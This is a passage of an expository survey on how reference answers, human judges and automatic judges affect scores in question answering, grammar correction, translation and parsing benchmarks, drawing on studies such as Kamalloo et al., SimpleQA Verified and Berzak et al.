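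The 12 systems produced 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs. Two authors judged each pair without knowing which system had produced the answer or whether it was a reference answer. They could use a search engine. The two disagreed on 202 pairs (13.6%, kappa 0.73), and a third judge settled those. The researchers then added the accepted answers to the reference list and rescored every system.

| System | Exact match | Human judges | BEM | InstructGPT as judge | GPT-4 as judge |
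|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 52.5% | 55.1% | 56.5% |
| FiD-KD | 50.8% | 73.1% | 65.8% | 70.4% | 69.4% |
| R2-D2 | 52.8% | 71.4% | 63.8% | 68.4% | 65.8% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6% | 71.4% | 63.5% | 77.1% | 68.8% |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9% | 75.8% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 68.8% |

Every system's score rose under human judgement, by 24 points on average. EMDR² ranked first on exact match, 58 questions ahead of few-shot InstructGPT, which ranked second to last. Human judgement removed that gap and put InstructGPT first, although its lead of eight questions over EMDR² was too small to show that it was the better system.

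All 12 systems are now outdated, but the result is still useful as evidence that exact match penalised some of them far more than others for the form of their answers.

The researchers also classified the 493 accepted pairs that exact match had rejected:

| Why the answer missed the reference | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | 50.3% | "citizens" and "ordinary citizens" |
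| Question with many possible answers | 20.6% | the US Postal Service as an example of a government monopoly |
| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" |
| Ambiguous question or wrong reference | about 14% | "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, where the right answer is "Mestizos" |

About half of the mismatches were therefore differences in wording, which a person can usually settle by comparing the answer with the reference. The others depend more on what the question means or on facts about the world, so a lenient judge is more likely to get them wrong.

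### How much of the reranking came from long answers

Kamalloo and colleagues report a Kendall's correlation of only 0.23 between exact match and human judgement. Kendall's correlation compares two rankings by counting the pairs of systems they put in the same order and subtracting the pairs they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

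Most of the disagreement comes from the two versions of InstructGPT. The published scores of the other ten systems alone give a correlation of about 0.66. The zero-shot version tended to reply in long statements, which almost never match a short reference exactly even when they contain it.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, tested the same model on the same benchmark with a more forgiving rule, which counted an answer as correct if a reference answer appeared anywhere in it. The model scored 50.7% under this rule and 65.5% with human judges, a gap of 14.8 points, compared with 58.8 points for the zero-shot version under exact match. The two studies used different selections of questions, but most of the larger gap probably came from answer formatting, which a better string-matching rule would have handled.

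The more forgiving string rule also ranked systems much as people did. Wang and colleagues compared five systems on Natural Questions and on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. They describe the human and automatic rankings as significantly different, but in their scores only one pair of neighbouring systems swapped places on Natural Questions, and none did on TriviaQA. Human judges still scored the systems 7 to 17 points higher, so the rule was much better at ranking systems than at measuring their accuracy.

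References written as patterns gave a similar result. Kamalloo and colleagues ran seven of their systems on 444 questions from CuratedTREC, a cleaned-up version of TREC's questions that uses regular expressions as references. Accuracy averaged 9.9 points higher under human judgement than under the patterns, and the ranking changed only for the two versions of InstructGPT. The best entrant from TREC's 2002 competition beat every modern system under the patterns, with 88.1%, but both versions of InstructGPT passed it under human judgement, by 1.9 and 2.9 points. The old system may have had an advantage over the new ones under the patterns, if the patterns were based partly on answers that it and its competitors had submitted.

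### Automatic judges and unsupported content

Kamalloo and colleagues also tested whether software could replace the human judges. They tried BEM, a classifier trained to detect when two answers to a question are equivalent, and they asked InstructGPT and GPT-4 whether each system's answer was correct, given the question and the reference. All three produced rankings much closer to the human one than exact match did, with Kendall correlations of 0.70 for BEM, 0.75 for InstructGPT and 0.79 for GPT-4.

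The automated judges had more trouble with long answers. The human judges rejected 86 of zero-shot InstructGPT's 301 answers, and 47 of these contained claims that the researchers could not attribute to any source. One such answer described in convincing detail how Jack Nicholson won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, though he won it in 1976. InstructGPT as judge accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. InstructGPT therefore accepted at least 35% (30/86) of the answers that the human judges rejected.

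As the judge, InstructGPT scored the zero-shot version only 5.7 points too high overall, because its false rejections offset some of its false acceptances. Its score of 77.1% means it accepted 232 answers. At least 30 of these were wrong, so it accepted at most 202 of the 215 correct answers and rejected at least 13. It scored the few-shot version 8 points too low. The judge therefore put the zero-shot version 9.3 points ahead of the few-shot version, while people put it 4.4 points behind.

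The researchers concluded in 2023 that there was no substitute for human evaluation. Later language models are much better judges, but the example shows why a judge that works well on short answers should be tested separately on long ones.

### The bias from checking only the mismatches

To save work, evaluators often accept every answer that matches a reference and ask people to check only the rest, as in *ChatEL*'s expert review of entity links. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and 50 answers match. Checkers accept 15 of the other 50, so the score is 65%. If 5 of the matched references were wrong, the system gave only 60 correct answers, but the checkers would not find the 5 errors because they don't review answers that match.

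Checking only the answers that miss the reference inflates the score when other answers match a wrong reference, even if the checkers make no mistakes. If *M* of *N* answers match the reference, *W* of those matches repeat a wrong reference, and checkers accept *A* of the remaining answers, the reported score is (*M* + *A*)/*N*. The true score is (*M* + *A* − *W*)/*N*.

The bias can also hide differences between systems. Suppose a second system gives the same answers as the first, except that it gets those 5 questions right. Only 45 of its answers match the references, but checkers accept 20 of the others, so it also scores 65% even though it is 5 points better. This could happen when one system has learned the annotators' mistakes from training data and the other has not.

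Kamalloo and colleagues had the information to avoid this problem, since their judges saw all 1,490 answers, including those that matched a reference. They describe adding accepted answers to the reference list but do not mention removing references the judges rejected. If they removed none, a system that answered "K'iche" to the question about Mexico would still have been marked correct.

A more recent study, *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026), rechecked only answers that the official scoring had marked wrong. The answers came from six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that answer questions about images. A language model judged 37,033 of them and accepted 31.5%, including "Air France" where the reference was "Airfrance". On ST-VQA, a benchmark about text in photographs, counting the accepted answers as correct raised scores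 by 7.5 to 10.8 points.

These gains are probably a good measure of how much strict matching lowered the systems' scores, because people who reviewed 570 of the judge's decisions agreed with 97.6% of its acceptances. But the judge received only the question, the references and the answer. Without the image, it could not detect a reference based on a misread sign, and it never checked answers that already matched a reference. The corrected scores are therefore not estimates of true accuracy.

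Checking a random sample of the matches would fix most of this problem with little extra work. In the first example, checking 20 of the 50 matches would find two of the five errors on average. The evaluator could then estimate that 10% of the matches were wrong and subtract 5 points from the score.

### How far blinding and search answer the charge of easy acceptance

Kamalloo and colleagues did not tell judges which system produced each answer or which answers were references. Judges therefore could not deliberately favour a system or simply defer to the references. They could still sometimes guess the system, because a reply in full sentences probably came from InstructGPT.

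Neither kind of blinding prevents anchoring or general leniency. The judges were also the authors, and an author who suspects that exact match is too strict may accept doubtful answers from every system alike.

Searching helps a judge catch answers that only sound right, but the proposed answer can influence what the judge searches for. A search for "former names of Beijing" will return several candidates, while "Jicheng Beijing" will mostly return pages that support Jicheng. The pages can also be wrong. Min and colleagues describe a question where Wikipedia falsely stated that Fort Hood was the most populous US military installation. Raters accepted Fort Hood as possibly correct, and a team of human trivia experts gave the same answer.

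The published numbers put some limits on how much the judges could have raised scores by accepting wrong answers. For EMDR², 160 of 301 answers matched a reference, and the judges accepted 60 of the other 141. If all 60 were wrong, the judges wrongly accepted 43% of the mismatches. The same calculation gives 24% for DPR and 67% for zero-shot InstructGPT. Rates that high are hard to believe when half of the accepted mismatches were simple rewordings. A smaller error rate is quite possible. If the judges accepted 10% of EMDR²'s wrong answers and all of its right ones, its corrected score would be about 70% instead of 73.1%, still 17 points above exact match.

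If the judges made mistakes independently, and equally often on good and bad answers, a 13.6% disagreement rate would mean that each was wrong about 7% of the time. A majority vote of three such judges would be wrong about 1.5% of the time. But this calculation leaves out errors that the judges share, such as trusting the same bad web page or applying the same lenient standard. Planting wrong answers, or asking the judges to write their own answers first, would have measured these shared errors.

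EfficientQA contains an example of a shared error. Its raters marked the answer "185 billion years ago" as possibly correct, though that date is long before the universe formed.

### Ambiguous and time-dependent questions

Some questions have several right answers because they are ambiguous. Min and colleagues give the example "who has the most superbowl rings", which could refer to a player, a team or anyone who has won one, including coaches. All three raters noticed the ambiguity, but each gave a different rating to the Pittsburgh Steelers, the right answer for teams. Two of them rated Tom Brady as definitely correct, although two coaches have more rings.

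Raters often disagree about which questions are ambiguous. In EfficientQA, they agreed 61.3% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.23. The organisers therefore treated a question as ambiguous if any of the three raters did. To count as unambiguous, a question also needed short answers from at least three of the five original annotators, and 51.5% of the questions met both conditions.

On these questions the definition of "correct" mattered much less. FB Hybrid scored 82.7% under the strict standard and 85.6% under the loose one, a gap of 2.9 points, compared with 12.5 on the full set. The ranking also barely changed. Two systems less than a point apart swapped places, though Min and colleagues say the ranking did not change at all. Ambiguity thus affected the systems' measured accuracy much more than their ranking.

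Answers that change over time cause a similar problem. For "when does the next episode of iZombie air?", Kamalloo and colleagues treat both February 26 and May 7, 2018, as correct, since the answer depends on when someone asks. EfficientQA's raters had to assume someone could have asked the question at any time since the web began, and to mark an answer as possibly correct if it was right at only some of those times. Wang and colleagues instead removed questions whose answers change, along with some that had badly flawed references, which cut their Natural Questions set from 3,610 questions to 3,020.

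Wang and colleagues also kept references with factual errors and judged answers against them. This makes the judging more consistent, and kappa on Natural Questions ranged from 0.86 to 0.92. But the judges could reject a reasonable answer. For example, one question asks where the greasers live in the novel *The Outsiders*, and the reference is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". The judges marked "the East Side of town" as incorrect, although the greasers live on the east side of Tulsa.

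References also go out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, identified the time-sensitive questions in five benchmarks and searched the web for the current answers. By July 2025, 24% of the references for these questions were outdated in Natural Questions and 37% in TriviaQA. The true figures may be lower, because people who checked a sample of the retrieved answers found only about 90% of them accurate. Oddly, GPT-4o-mini apparently gave the current answer to almost every time-sensitive Natural Questions item with an outdated reference, perhaps because the same model had extracted the "current" answers from the search results.

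The best policy depends on what the evaluation is for. A test of a search assistant can attach a date to each question and expect the answer for that date. A test of general knowledge can leave out questions whose answers change. For ambiguous questions, evaluators can report a strict and a loose score, as EfficientQA did, to show how much the result depends on interpretation. If they accept any defensible reading without saying so, scores go up and readers can't tell why.

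### Recent benchmarks and audited answer keys

Newer benchmarks are designed to avoid these problems by using questions that have only one acceptable answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test of models' stored knowledge in which each question asks for a single fact, normally makes clear how much detail is required, and has an answer that Wikipedia supports. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) presents 4,326 questions whose answers should be indisputable and not change over time. A language model grades the replies against the reference, so differences in wording matter much less than under exact match.

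SimpleQA's references came from free-form annotation. One person wrote each question and answer, a second answered it without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two agreed. A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions and disagreed with the reference on 5.6%. Researchers traced half of these disagreements to real problems with the question, so they estimated an error rate of about 3%. But they also inspected only mismatches, so they would miss an error if all three people relied on the same mistaken web page.

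Selecting hard questions makes bad references more common. For most questions, OpenAI required at least one of two GPT models to answer incorrectly, and a question with a wrong reference will usually look hard. Suppose 3% of questions have wrong references, and models miss all of these and half of the rest. Nearly 6% of the missed questions then have wrong references.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) audited a smaller version of SimpleQA in *SimpleQA Verified*. They first removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics, often favouring questions that three leading models had all missed. They then compared the sources for the remaining 1,218 questions, corrected some answers and removed 145 questions (12%) that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources. That share is far above OpenAI's 3%, but the selection of hard questions and a stricter standard could explain much of the difference.

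The audit also changed which numbers count as correct. One reference gives 8,282 UN Volunteers in 2019, and the new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. On the same 1,073 questions, these ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4. Some of the gain is fair, because sources often give slightly different figures. But one question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle, and the key accepts any answer within about 5% of the reference, so a lucky estimate can now pass. Haas and colleagues then removed 73 easy questions to keep the test difficult, and the score fell to 55.6, close to the original 55.1 although the answer key had changed considerably.

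Models with search tools score almost perfectly on the final references, which is some evidence that the references are mostly sound. Such scores would be unlikely if many references were wrong, unless the models and the auditors relied on the same faulty pages.

Even with a good answer key, a model's score can depend on how often it guesses. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports the share of questions that models answer correctly, so declining to answer earns no credit. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models to give their best guess, and the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%.

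Other audits focus on the questions that models fail. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reviewed 237 facts because four leading models had all missed at least one question about them, and removed 43 (18%). A further check of 50 facts on which three of the four models had given wrong answers found 3 errors. Model failures are evidently a good guide to bad questions, but the review did not cover questions that the models answered "correctly" by repeating a wrong reference.

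*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of multiple-choice medical questions, partly closed this gap. Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 questions: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve tested models got wrong, and a random sample of 60 that all twelve got right. The auditor did not know which group a question came from or what the models had answered. It chose its own answer before rating the official one, which reduces anchoring, although it could already see the official answer. A second reviewer, told to defend the official answer, examined each of the auditor's 136 objections and upheld 125.

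Removing those 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and changed the ranking only by breaking a tie between two models. The audit also shows that agreement among models cannot replace checking. On 94 of the questions that every model had missed, at least eight models chose the same unofficial answer. The reviewers faulted the official answer in 59 of these but accepted it in the other 35. Both rounds of review relied on language models, so doctors might have reached a different count.

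## Grammar correction and translation: editing the output to make the reference

The answer to a factual question is often only a few words long, so a careful answer key can cover most acceptable versions. A whole sentence can vary in many more ways. In translation and grammar correction, researchers therefore also use a method between free-form annotation and posthoc verification. An editor changes the system's output only as much as needed to make it acceptable. The edited sentence becomes the reference, and software calculates the score from the changes.

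### Why a fixed set of references is too small

A learner's sentence with five errors, each with four acceptable fixes, has 4⁵ = 1,024 acceptable corrections, but most grammar-correction benchmarks supply one. Adding references helps only a little. Choshen and Abend (2018) showed in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* that valid corrections have a long-tailed distribution, so no practical number of references will cover them.

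Professional translators differ widely too. *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2016) uses Chinese news sentences that four teams translated into English under the same guidelines, which stressed faithfulness to the source. The four versions averaged only 0.33 on Meteor, a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for synonyms. One team wrote "But all this is beyond your control" where another wrote "But you can't choose that."

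### Measuring translation errors by editing

Translation edit rate (TER) is the amount of editing that would turn a system's output into a reference translation:

edit rate = number of edits / average number of words in the references

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a block of words. Each edit counts as one, and if there are several references, the software uses the one closest to the output. In *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) proposed a human-targeted version, HTER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into a "targeted" reference that an editor made by editing that output.

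In one of their examples, the reference is "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times", and the system wrote "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". Turning the output into the reference takes one move ("this week"), two replacements ("the Saudis" becomes "Saudi Arabia") and one insertion ("American"), so the edit rate is 4/13, or 31%. An editor working from the output would perhaps add only "American", for a rate of 1/13, or 8%. An editor who thought "American" was unnecessary would change nothing, and the rate would be zero.

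Snover and colleagues tested the method on 100 Arabic sentences translated by a weak system and a strong one. The four editors were native English speakers who worked out the meaning from four existing translations. The average edit rate fell by about a third, from 49.6% against the closest existing translation to 33.5% against the single targeted reference. The gap between the two systems grew from 7.2 points to 12.5, because differences in wording had made up a larger share of the strong system's apparent errors. In an earlier pilot with more experienced editors, the average edit rate fell by half.

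The comparison was small, and the researchers had coached the editors to minimise the edit rate. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues repeated it without coaching in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?* (2016), using nine language pairs and output from 131 systems. HTER correlated with people's ratings of how well a translation conveyed the meaning at between 0.54 and 0.78, depending on the language pair. With ordinary references, the same formula's correlation was between 0.04 and 0.51. Other formulas improved similarly with targeted references, so the choice of reference mattered more than the way of counting edits.

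The main drawback is the time editing takes. Snover and colleagues' editors needed three to seven minutes per sentence. At five minutes each, 100 sentences take more than eight hours. Editors also have to do new work for each new system wherever its output differs from earlier output.

### What editors leave in and what they change needlessly

A wrong word that the editor leaves in place isn't counted as an error, just as with a false acceptance in posthoc verification. Snover and colleagues looked for such errors by having other annotators check the targeted references without seeing the system's output. They changed 0.63 words per sentence on average, mostly small slips such as verb agreement, and the average HTER rose. The researchers concluded that the editors had "typically erred in favor of the system output". On a 25-word sentence, 0.63 words is at most 2.5 points of edit rate, far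 less than the 16 points that targeted references removed. But a checker who sees only the edited sentence and the existing translations may share the editor's view of what is good enough.

Editors can also change more than they need to. Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Translation Human Evaluation*, studied 603 sentences from TED talks, which nine systems had translated from Dutch to German and from Romanian to Italian. Professional translators corrected every output, working from the original sentence.

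| Reference | Dutch to German | Romanian to Italian |
|---|---|---|
| One independent translation | 66.1% | 61.6% |
| The system's own corrected output | 30.0% | 31.3% |
| The closest of all nine corrected outputs | 23.8% | 23.6% |

For about a third of the sentences, a system's output was closer to the corrected version of some other system's output than to the corrected version of its own. HTER therefore probably overstates the number of necessary edits, although part of the last drop could come from mistakes that two systems shared and one translator missed. Corrected outputs are also partly reusable, since six or seven from other systems gave the same edit rate as the corrected version of a system's own output.

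The number of edits is also a poor measure of how serious an error is. In one Italian output, an aircraft with no flaps, hinges or ailerons became one with no flowers, balconies or lists. The edit rate was only 14%, but people rated the translation 28 out of 100. Another output referred to a group of female friends as male, and correcting this required changing several word endings. Its edit rate was 48%, but people rated it 88.

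### Whether a visible reference biases raters

People can also rate a translation instead of editing it. Researchers often show raters a reference so that they don't need to know the source language. The reference, rather than the output, could then anchor their judgement, leading them to favour translations that resemble it.

Fomicheva and Specia had 25 people, in five groups of five, rate the same 100 machine translations from 1 to 5. Four groups each saw a different reference, and the fifth saw the Chinese source. Average scores in the four reference groups ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. For the output "But all this is beyond the control of you", the average was 3.4 in the group whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control", and between 2.0 and 2.8 in the other three. Pairs of raters with the same reference agreed slightly more than pairs with different ones (kappa 0.197 against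 0.163). The researchers concluded that references strongly bias raters. However, they had chosen sentences whose similarity to the four references varied most, which would make any such bias look larger than usual.

In *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) found mistakes in how the confidence intervals were calculated. After correction, the intervals for the two kappa values overlapped. The 0.76-point spread in average scores between the groups was also weak evidence, because the averages of individual raters who shared a reference differed by as much as 0.97 points.

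Ma and colleagues then ran a different test on the same 100 translations and on 70 from English to Spanish. Professional translators corrected each output without seeing a reference. Crowd workers rated the outputs twice, once against the ordinary reference and once against the corrected output, with at least 15 ratings per translation each time. If raters penalised good translations for being worded differently from the reference, those translations would score low against the ordinary reference and high against the corrected output. Almost none did, and the two sets of scores had correlations of 0.885 and 0.854. One of the two clear exceptions came from an error in the reference. In the other, the system translated "a straightforward man" as a simple man and the reference translated it as a sincere one, both acceptable.

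This is good evidence against a large bias on individual sentences. It can't rule out that a reference makes raters harsher or more lenient overall, because the researchers standardised the scores, which removes any such shift.

Bentivogli and colleagues found signs of bias in their larger dataset, where linguists rated every output once against the source and once against a reference. Ratings against the source correlated at about 0.54 with the edit rate from the nine corrected outputs, compared with 0.45 for ratings against the reference. With the edit rate from the independent reference, the correlations were about 0.20 for ratings against the source and 0.36 for ratings against the reference. Raters who saw the reference therefore gave lower scores to outputs that were worded differently from it. Some of those lower scores may have been reasonable given a reference that had departed from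 the source, but raters who can read the source don't have this problem.

### Closest corrections for learners' sentences

Software usually scores grammar correction by listing the system's changes to the learner's sentence and the changes in the reference, then calculating precision and recall from the changes that match. The usual summary is F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight.

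In *How Good (really) are Grammatical Error Correction Systems?* (2021), Rozovskaya and Roth compared ordinary references with "closest golds", which annotators made by correcting the system's output with as few edits as possible. In one example, a learner wrote that "the settings are very reallistic and the actors had a great performance". The system fixed the spelling and deleted "a". The ordinary reference fixed the spelling and changed "had" to "gave", so only one of the system's two edits matched, and precision and recall were both 50%. The annotator who corrected the system's output kept both of its edits and changed "performance" to "performances". This reference had three edits, and the system had made two of them and no others, so precision was 100% and recall was 67%.

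The study used 100 sentences from each of four datasets, two in English and two in Russian. One neural system corrected both English datasets, and each Russian dataset had its own. These systems can produce a ranked list of alternative corrections, and the annotators edited those ranked 1st, 2nd, 5th and 10th. The table gives F0.5 for the 1st and 10th.

| Dataset | Top output, ordinary reference | Top output, closest correction | Tenth output, ordinary reference | Tenth output, closest correction |
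|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-14 (English) | 55.9 | 73.0 | 37.6 | 71.4 |
| BEA (English) | 58.4 | 77.8 | 34.9 | 71.3 |
| RULEC (Russian) | 50.5 | 67.1 | 23.4 | 55.0 |
| Lang8 (Russian) | 46.7 | 51.8 | 27.3 | 48.1 |

Rozovskaya and Roth summarise the result by saying that real performance is 20 to 40 points better than standard evaluations show. That range fits the lower-ranked outputs, which gained about 19 to 36 points. The top-ranked outputs, which a user would normally see, gained only 5 to 19. Later papers have repeated the 20-to-40-point figure without this distinction.

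One annotator corrected all the outputs for each dataset, and the study reports no second check like the one for HTER. A second check matters because an annotator who leaves a bad edit in place raises the system's precision, and one who overlooks an error the system missed raises its recall. The example may include one of these mistakes, since "had great performances" keeps the verb that the ordinary reference corrected.

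The researchers also scored each output against the corrections made for the other outputs. On BEA, the top output then scored 60 to 64, close to the 58.4 it scored against the ordinary reference and far below the 77.8 it scored against its own correction. Most of the gain therefore depended on using a reference made from that output. This could have happened because the output was one of many good corrections, or because the annotator left some of its faults alone. To distinguish between these explanations, a second annotator would have to judge the disputed edits without knowing where they came from.

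### Whether leaving errors alone still pays

Choshen and Abend argue that sparse references encourage systems to leave errors uncorrected, and the formula for F0.5 explains why. If a system proposes *N* edits, the reference contains *G*, and *M* of them match, then

F0.5 = 1.25*M* / (*N* + 0.25*G*)

Another edit raises the score only if its chance of matching the reference is above F0.5/1.25. For a system scoring 58%, the threshold is about 47%. If the system can fix an error but has only a 30% chance of choosing the same wording as the reference, it will score higher on average by leaving the error uncorrected. In Rozovskaya and Roth's samples, the references contained 1.6 to 2.4 times as many edits as the top outputs.

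Closest corrections largely remove this incentive, because the annotator should keep a valid edit however it is worded. Missed errors still lower the score, because the annotator has to fix them and each fix counts against recall. Even against their own closest corrections, the top outputs had a recall of only 26% to 53%. F0.5 makes this low recall easy to overlook. On BEA, the top output had 88.4% precision and 52.5% recall, which gives an F0.5 of 77.8 but an F1 of 65.9.

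On BEA, the second-ranked output contained 180 attempted corrections, compared with 125 in the top output. It scored 10 points lower than the top output against ordinary references, but 4.7 points higher against closest corrections. The annotator needed 55 further edits to finish correcting it, compared with 86 for the top output. On the other three datasets, the top output needed less further editing.

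### Language models that rewrite fluently

Language models often rewrite a whole sentence where an older system would have changed a word or two. In a 2023 human evaluation, *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?*, ChatGPT left fewer errors uncorrected than the other systems but was less likely to make minimal edits. Such rewrites score poorly against references in which annotators changed as little as possible.

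Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, measured how badly this affects ERRANT, a standard tool for comparing edits with references. Across 12 correction systems, ERRANT's scores had a correlation of 0.386 with human judgements. Adding two sets of fluent rewrites changed it to −0.576. Two extreme points can shift this kind of correlation greatly, and the correlation between rankings fell less, from 0.364 to −0.130. Even so, ERRANT was no longer useful for ranking the systems. Metrics that compare the output with the learner's sentence, without a reference, were much less affected, but Ryu and colleagues warn that fluency alone does not make a rewrite a valid correction.

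*Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (Labib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also directly compares 1,730 corrections by GPT-4o with the references they differed from. Two other language models chose between the versions, and human evaluators settled the 36% of cases where the models disagreed. GPT-4o's version was better in 35.6% of cases, equally good in 38.2% and worse in 26.2%. Asking which version is better is a stricter test than asking whether one is acceptable, so this is good evidence that many mismatches are not errors. However, like some of the question-answering studies, this one reviewed only mismatches.

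The model in that comparison had also been trained further on learners' sentences with reference corrections, which raised its F0.5 on BEA from 45.9 to 66.0. The original GPT-4o probably rewrites more freely, but Labib and colleagues did not judge its mismatches in the same way. The study therefore can't show how much of the 20-point improvement came from better grammar and how much came from closer imitation of the annotators' style.

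An editor may see nothing wrong with a fluent rewrite that no longer means what the learner intended. Östling, Gillholm and colleagues (2023) designed their study of Swedish learners' texts, *Evaluation of really good grammatical error correction*, to catch these changes in meaning. An annotator first edited the output without seeing a reference, so that its wording would not influence the edits. The software then displayed the reference, and the annotator either confirmed that the meanings matched or went back to editing with the reference hidden again. GPT-3, an early language model, came close to human correctors on grammar (3.7 out of 4, against 3.9) and fluency (3.6 against 3.8), but it preserved meaning no better than much weaker systems and less well than the human correctors.

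Other researchers keep the older references and try to make language models edit less. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) does this by changing the prompts and giving the model sentences in batches. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) combines several outputs from the same model by voting on each edit, which raises F0.5 but does not address missed errors.

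Scoring against minimal-edit references is reasonable for some uses. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that benchmarks based on learners' writing favour precision because a wrong suggestion does more harm than a missed error. A student who wants to know which words were wrong gets little help from a rewritten paragraph, even if it is better written. Someone preparing a letter may well prefer the rewrite, and for that use a low score against these references is not evidence of a bad system.

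## Tagging and parsing: how far reviewers follow the machine

An editor who corrects one system's translation makes a reference for that output. Linguists do the same kind of editing when they build treebanks, which are large collections of grammatically labelled sentences. A program labels the sentences first, a step called pre-annotation, and the linguists correct its labels. Any error they leave uncorrected becomes part of the reference and affects the score of every system later tested against it.

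Part-of-speech tagging gives each word a grammatical category. In "You need help", "you" is a pronoun, "need" a verb and "help" a noun. Dependency parsing links each word to the word it depends on, called its head, and names the relation between them. Here "need" is the head of both "you", its subject, and "help", its object. The unlabelled attachment score is the share of words for which a parser finds the right head, while the labelled attachment score also requires the right relation. A parser that attaches "help" to "need" but mislabels the relation gets credit for the word only in the unlabelled score.

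### Correcting a tagger in the Penn Treebank

The Penn Treebank, a collection of over 4.5 million words of American English, did much to make pre-annotation standard. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) reports an experiment from the start of the project that compared pre-annotation with tagging from scratch. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four 2,000-word texts by hand, then corrected a program's tags on four others.

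| | Tagging from scratch | Correcting the program |
|---|---|---|
| Time per 1,000 words | 44 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Disagreement between annotators | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Disagreement with a benchmark | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Correcting automatic output was faster, more consistent and more accurate than annotating from scratch. Excluding one text, which was full of a symbol the guidelines did not cover, reduced disagreement between the correctors to 3.5%. Later treebank projects in German, French, Arabic and other languages also started from automatic output.

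The design favoured correcting. The annotators always tagged first, so they had more practice by the time they corrected, and their training had included 15 hours of correcting but only 6 of tagging. The researchers had also adapted the benchmark from the existing tags of the Brown Corpus, an older collection from which the program had learned. They revised the benchmark by hand, but where two tags were defensible, it may still have kept the one the program usually chose. An annotator who left that tag alone would then have been counted as right.

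The project's annotators later proofread over a million words of corrected parses at about 4,000 words an hour. Marcus and colleagues report that at that speed the annotators could find gross errors but had no time to check, for example, whether they agreed with the attachment of every prepositional phrase.

### Three reference sets for the same sentences

Berzak, Huang and colleagues tested whether annotators who correct a machine's output produce labels biased towards that output (*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, 2016). They used two parsers, Turbo and RBG, each with its own tagger. The parsers were trained on web text, but the test sentences came from exam essays by learners of English. Such a mismatch is common when researchers build a treebank for a new kind of text.

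The annotators were five students with two months of training and five months of experience building a treebank of learner English. For each of 360 sentences (6,979 words and punctuation marks), the researchers assigned the students' roles at random. One student labelled the sentence from scratch and another reviewed the result, which gave a human-based reference. A third reviewed the output of the Turbo parser and a fourth reviewed that of the RBG parser, which gave two parser-based references. The fifth judged the differences between the three versions.

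Reviewers did not know whether the labels came from a person or a parser. They had to act on every word, either deleting a marker to approve its labels or typing a correction after the marker. In one example, the suggested analysis treated "help" in "you need help" as a verb, and the reviewer changed both its tag and its relation. Because approval also took an action, the design should have weakened the default effect, so missed errors were more likely due to anchoring or difficulty.

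The researchers then scored both parsers' original output against all three reference sets. These are the labelled attachment scores:

| Reference set | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Human-based | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Reviewed Turbo output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Reviewed RBG output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers were practically equal on the human-based set, but each was clearly ahead on the set made from its own output. On average, a parser scored 3.9 points higher on its own reviewed output than on its rival's. This bias can determine which parser appears better. A team that built its test set from Turbo's output would find Turbo 4.3 points better than RBG, while a team that used RBG's output would find RBG 3.5 points better.

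Each parser also scored higher on the other parser's reviewed output than on the human-based set, by 2.5 points on average. Berzak and colleagues attribute this shared bias to patterns that are common to both parsers but not found in the work of people annotating from scratch. The bias raises the scores of parsers in general, even those that had no part in making the references, so parsing looks closer to solved than it is.

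Together the two effects add 6.3 points and remove more than a third of the parsers' apparent errors. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the work on corrected versions of the learners' sentences.

The parser-specific effect is better supported. In each parser-based set, one reviewer drawn at random from the same five people checked each sentence, so the only systematic difference between the sets was which parser supplied the suggestions. The shared effect is harder to interpret because the human-based set could contain mistakes that both parsers avoided.

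### Which labels the judges preferred

The fifth student ranked the competing labels wherever the sets disagreed, to find out which set was better. The student saw the options in random order and without their sources. The entity-linking experiment had no such test.

| Comparison | Tags | Heads | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-based set against reviewed Turbo output | 64.3% | 64.0% | 61.5% |
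| Human-based set against reviewed RBG output | 56.7% | 61.4% | 57.7% |
| Reviewer had approved a choice only Turbo made | 85.4% | 78.7% | 80.7% |
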